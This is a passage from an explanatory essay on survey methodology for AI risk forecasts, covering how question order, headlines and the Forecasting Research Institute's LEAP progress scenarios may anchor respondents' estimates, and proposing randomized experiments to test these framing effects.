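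According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as human, these results count against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals, but don't settle whether such talk affects funding, regulation or the topics that institutions pursue.

The other two groups of readers are more relevant to question order. People who read about immediate harms and then rated existential risks did something similar to the ESPAI respondents who rated familiar harms before questions about extinction. The group that read about benefits comes closest to testing the predictions above. The article concentrates on distraction and doesn't give coefficients for how either group changed its ratings of existential risk, but Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so anyone could calculate them.

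The results would still not directly measure the effect of a survey question. Five headlines contain more information than a question such as "How much will AI benefit society?", which suggests that the question would have a smaller effect. But a reader can forget a headline, while a person who answers a question has to take a position and may then want to stick to it.

### Concern and probability

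Someone can become more concerned about extinction because they have thought harder about how terrible it would be, without thinking it any more likely. Grace and colleagues make this point about their own list of harms. Of the researchers who rated the spread of false information, 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern, but they may have considered it especially likely, especially damaging, or both.

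Hoes and Gilardi had the same problem in their first study, where they asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm. A reader who learns that experts fear rogue AI might decide that it *could* destroy humanity, but still doubt that it will. Hoes and Gilardi recognised that the question might mix up likelihood and impact, and later added a separate rating for each. The likelihood rating, which covers the next ten years, is the closest to a probability. But the article reports coefficients for that rating only for immediate harms, so the published finding that extinction headlines raise people's assessments of existential risk rests on the question about capability.

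Even a rating of likelihood on a ten-point scale doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. A person who moves from 2 to 3 might have raised their estimate from one in a million to one in a thousand, or from 10% to 20%. The studies are therefore good evidence that reading material can change attitudes to extinction risk, but we can't use them to predict how far it would move an estimate of 5%.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for getting people to act, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that reminders of death make people defensive and lead them to play down or reject what they have heard.

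If that happened in surveys, reading about extinction should lower people's estimates of it. Hoes and Gilardi found the opposite effect, at least on what people thought AI could do. Both findings could be true, since people may accept that a danger exists and still not want to campaign about it. But the message test is not a reliable basis for predicting the probabilities people state in surveys.

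At Harvard, Kestin and Soares measured both concern and probability. Their audience's mean estimate of existential risk rose by about 6 points after the event, and agreement that the risk should be a global priority also increased. The share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. The median response on priority was already "strongly agree" before the event, so at least half of the audience could not give a higher answer afterward. A survey of people who are initially less concerned would be better for comparing changes in concern with changes in probability.

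### Testing benefit questions before extinction

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied whether people answer questions about AI's benefits before estimating the probability that it will cause human extinction. A surveyor could run one cheaply by randomly assigning people to five groups and asking all of them the same question about extinction, with an open answer.

| Group | What comes before the extinction question | Purpose |
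|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Baseline |
| 2 | Four neutral questions, such as how often people use AI | Shows the effect of merely thinking about AI |
| 3 | Four questions about AI's benefits | Shows the effect of benefits |
| 4 | Four questions about AI's immediate harms | Shows the effect of harms |
| 5 | The benefit questions, after an introduction saying that questions about risks will follow | Tests whether presenting the topics as a pair produces contrast |

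The earlier questions should ask for answers in words. If people first estimated a 70% probability that AI will cure cancer, that number could anchor their answer to the extinction question, and the surveyor could not tell its effect from the effect of thinking about cures. Questions about concern and policy should come after the extinction question in every group, so that they can't influence the estimate.

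The standard deviation of the ESPAI's extinction estimates was about 23 percentage points. With that much variation, each group would need about 920 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in means. Five groups would need 4,600 people, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third study. The analyst should also compare the answers in log-odds or by rank.

The first group should also answer the benefit questions, after giving its extinction estimate. The surveyor could then check whether optimism about benefits correlates more strongly with low extinction estimates when the benefit questions come first, as dating did with happiness in the 1988 experiment. If so, the earlier questions are widening the gap between optimists' and pessimists' estimates, even if the median stays at 5%.

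## Scenarios placed before the question: the 2025 expert panel

Some surveys describe possible futures in detail before asking people how likely they are. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it has surveyed roughly once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. The institute also surveyed superforecasters and the public. One question in the first wave led to an argument over whether its scenarios had anchored the panelists. That question was about AI progress, but a survey about catastrophe could use scenarios in the same way.

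### Three pictures of 2030

Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at that point, choose each description as "best matching" the general level of AI progress. The descriptions covered what AI could do, whether or not people used it that way. An ability counted only if AI was about as reliable as a human professional and cost no more.

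| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Automated labs make quick but incremental advances | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
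| Self-driving cars | Can't yet drive everywhere | Go anywhere a human driver can | Also go off-road, and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |
| Experts' average answer | 28% | 49% | 23% |

Murphy and colleagues highlight the figures for slow and rapid progress. The 49% is what remains.

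### Whether the slowest scenario was slow enough

Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected to the question in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. In Bouchard's view, even the slow scenario described artificial general intelligence or something close to it. Panelists who expected AI to stagnate would find no scenario that matched their view, and would see a great deal of progress presented as the minimum. Bouchard worried that this had anchored people on high levels of progress. Bouchard would have made the lowest scenario one of stagnation or modest improvement.

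Research on answer options somewhat supports this worry, because people often treat the middle of a scale as typical. The moderate scenario was in the middle here, and the experts gave it an average probability of almost 50%. But they could also have rated it highest because they judged it the most likely from the evidence.

Connacher Murphy, the LEAP report's first author, replied beneath the post that the words "best matching" allowed respondents to choose the slow scenario even if they expected less progress than it described. Murphy added that describing every possibility would make the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other questions covered a wider range. One of these, in the same wave, asked how AI's impact on society by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies. The scale ran from Level 5, for an impact like that of a leading brand of windscreen wipers, to Level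 10, for one like the rise of humans.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, also defended the question. He doubted that the scenarios could have had a huge effect without raising the answers to other questions or visibly clashing with them. He also argued that if panelists had thought the slow scenario very hard to reach, they would have expected the world to fall short of it, and "slow" would have received much more than 28%.

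The phrase "best matching" lets a pessimist about progress answer consistently, but the list can still influence people, as other answer menus can. Tereick later agreed that the institute could have phrased the question better, perhaps by adding an option for progress slower than all three scenarios.

Part of the argument was about how good AI already was. Tereick thought most of the slow scenario was close to what AI could do in 2025, and Murphy said some people believed it had already happened. Murphy and colleagues summarised the scenario as a plateau close to current levels. Bouchard pointed out that forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032, after the scenario's deadline.

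The slow scenario now looks cautious, at least on software. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that public models could complete half of its tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That is well beyond the 8 hours in the scenario, although METR's tasks are not freelance jobs.

The scenarios may still have influenced the panel. A description that turns out to be accurate can still pull people's answers towards it, just as a high anchor pulled estimates of the Mississippi's length closer to the truth. LEAP's experts have underestimated progress on at least one question that can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted the best AI model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A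 model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. If the scenarios raised expectations, they may have made the panel's forecasts more accurate.

### What one version of the question can show

Tereick's argument from the 28% is weaker than it looks. Panelists may have given "slow" a low share because they found that scenario unambitious, or because the scenarios led them to expect more progress. Tereick allowed for the second explanation only if the effect was extremely strong, but said the answers did not prove that there was no effect.

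Comparing the answers with those to other questions would reveal only a very large distortion. For example, the median expert predicted that driverless cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, but nobody can say what share for the slow scenario this implies, so a distortion of 10 percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

Bouchard compared Tereick's reasoning to judging a drug without a control group, and argued that the institute would have to test at least two versions of the question. As examples of how much wording can matter, Bouchard cited the 750,000-fold fall in the public's estimate of extinction risk and the 69-year gap between the ESPAI's forecasts for tasks and occupations. Murphy agreed that framing matters but considered the public's result a separate problem of measuring very low probabilities. Murphy seems right. The two examples show why a test is necessary,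 but we can't use them to estimate how far a forecast of 23% or 28% would move.

The institute also misreported the results at first, giving a 23% chance of the rapid scenario when panelists had actually predicted a share of votes. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it otherwise. The panelist should predict an average share of 26% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%). After criticism from Bouchard and titotal, the institute corrected the wording by early December 2025. The report now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

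*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a later study, used very similar scenarios but did report probabilities. It surveyed 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, among others, between October 2025 and February 2026.

| Group | What the average describes | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Expected share of votes | 28% | 49% | 23% |
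| Economists | Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | Probability | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | Probability | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The economists' average for rapid progress was 0.61 lower in log-odds than the LEAP experts' average. The change from vote shares to probabilities could explain some of the gap, since people who expect the panel to disagree should predict a vote share for an unlikely scenario that is larger than the probability they give it. But the respondents and dates also differed. Because both surveys used much the same slow scenario, comparing them can't show whether a less ambitious slow scenario would have lowered expectations.

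The institute could test Tereick's extra option by giving a random half of the panel a fourth choice, "slower than all of these". Anyone who expected so little progress should already have been counting it as "slow", so the new option should take its share only from "slow". If the shares for "moderate" and "rapid" also fell, the original list must have inflated them.

This result could still arise because the fourth option lowers people's expectations or because partition dependence spreads their answers over the longer list. To distinguish these causes, a third group could receive an extra option at the other end, "faster than all of these". Partition dependence would again reduce the shares for both "slow" and "moderate", whereas anchoring on the more ambitious list should reduce "slow" in particular.

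### LEAP's own tests

Murphy and colleagues write that by November 2025 the institute had tested different default values in the survey's interactive charts and different orders of options within questions, and would publish the results later. They also planned to vary the wording and order of the questions. Murphy told Bouchard that LEAP was including tests of framing and of the "elicitation environment" to make sure its results were not too sensitive to them, and asked for ideas.

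LEAP's panelists can answer by dragging points on a chart, and each point's default position could act as an anchor. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt asked people to predict the results of three economics studies, and randomly varied the reference values, the units, the range of the slider and whether people used a slider or typed a number. These variations mostly had little effect on the forecasts, though people gave higher ones when the slider covered a wider range. That is mildly reassuring about LEAP's charts, but it provides little evidence about how pages of description affect answers.

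The institute does not seem to have published results from LEAP's framing tests by December 2026. Its reports on the fourth wave, from late 2025, and the eighth, from April and May 2026, give new forecasts but do not compare different wordings.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys, and presents LEAP's repeated questioning of the same people as an attempt to address some of them. Repetition helps measure change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on the scale that runs from windscreen wipers to the rise of humans. The scale was the same both times, so a constant framing effect can't explain the rise. But such an effect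 could have made both averages too high or too low, and repeating the question would not reveal it.

### Why describing an outcome might make it seem likelier

Scenarios could also influence forecasts in ways other than anchoring. Psychologists have found that people often consider an outcome more likely after imagining or explaining it. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory were more likely to predict one. Carroll found a similar effect when people imagined a college football team having a good or bad season.

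Explaining an outcome can have the same effect even when people know the outcome is hypothetical. In 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues gave participants a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain why the patient might later have done something, such as attempting suicide or running for political office. Participants then judged that event more likely, although they knew the researchers did not know whether it had happened.

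Derek Koehler reviewed this research in 1991 and proposed a single explanation. When people imagine or explain an outcome, they temporarily assume it is true and look at the evidence from that point of view. They more easily notice facts that fit the outcome and think less about the alternatives. If Koehler is right, any task that makes people temporarily treat an outcome as true should increase their confidence in it, even if the task doesn't ask them to imagine anything.

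Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely, if the event is hard to picture. In 1985, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Students thought they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were easy to imagine, such as headaches, and less likely when they were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. A scenario in which AI takes over by means that readers can't picture might therefore make them less worried.

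In the experiment closest to a forecast of catastrophe, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The analysts made a conjunction error, giving the second event roughly three times the probability of the first, a difference of about 1.2 in log-odds. The respondents were professionals and both estimates were below 1%, so the effect is not limited to students or to evenly balanced outcomes.

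Each group in these experiments considered one outcome, whereas LEAP's panelists read about three. Thinking about an alternative tends to weaken the effect of imagining or explaining an outcome, so the effects of the three descriptions may largely have cancelled each other out. But the descriptions could not make stagnation easier to imagine, because none of them described it. Koehler's account therefore supports Bouchard's concern about the missing scenario more than it supports any suspicion that the vivid description of rapid progress inflated the 23%.

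There is much less evidence on catastrophe itself. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read either a detailed account of an AI catastrophe or nothing, and then asked both groups for the probability of one as a percentage. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments measured ratings, and the Harvard survey had no comparison group. In 2024, AI Impacts published ten arguments that AI is an existential risk and invited readers to react. Such reactions can show which arguments people find convincing, but not how much each one changes the probability they would give, since someone may find an argument persuasive because they already agree with its conclusion.

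### From progress to catastrophe

LEAP's first three waves included no question about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Its scenarios could influence such an estimate only if they raised the amount of progress people expect, the effect lasted until people reached a question about catastrophe, and people believed that faster progress makes catastrophe more likely. Nobody has tested the first of these conditions.

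Most people who worry about AI would accept that last step. But the rapid scenario describes cancer cures, safer cars and helpful robots, and mentions no disasters. Reading it might make powerful AI seem benign, and so lower people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe even as it raises their expectations of progress.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect might be. Suppose a respondent puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% if progress is slow, 3% if it is moderate and 10% if it is rapid. If we treat the LEAP experts' averages as probabilities for illustration, the overall chance would be about 4.1%. With the economists' probabilities it would be 3.2%, about 0.24 lower in log-odds. If the respondent thought that only rapid progress could cause a catastrophe, the same switch would lower the estimate by about two-fifths, or 0.5 in log-odds. Even that is far smaller than the shift of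 13.3 in the public's estimate of extinction from AI. To have a comparable effect, the scenarios would have to distort expectations of progress by far more than the gap between these two surveys.

A description of the catastrophe itself could influence answers more directly, because it would not have to change respondents' views of progress first. To measure this, a surveyor could randomly assign respondents to read a detailed account of an AI takeover, an equally detailed account of AI turning out well, both, or neither, and then ask everyone the same open question. Answers from the group that read both would show whether the two accounts cancel out. Another group could read the same reasons for expecting a takeover without the story, to separate the effect of a vivid story from that of a good argument.
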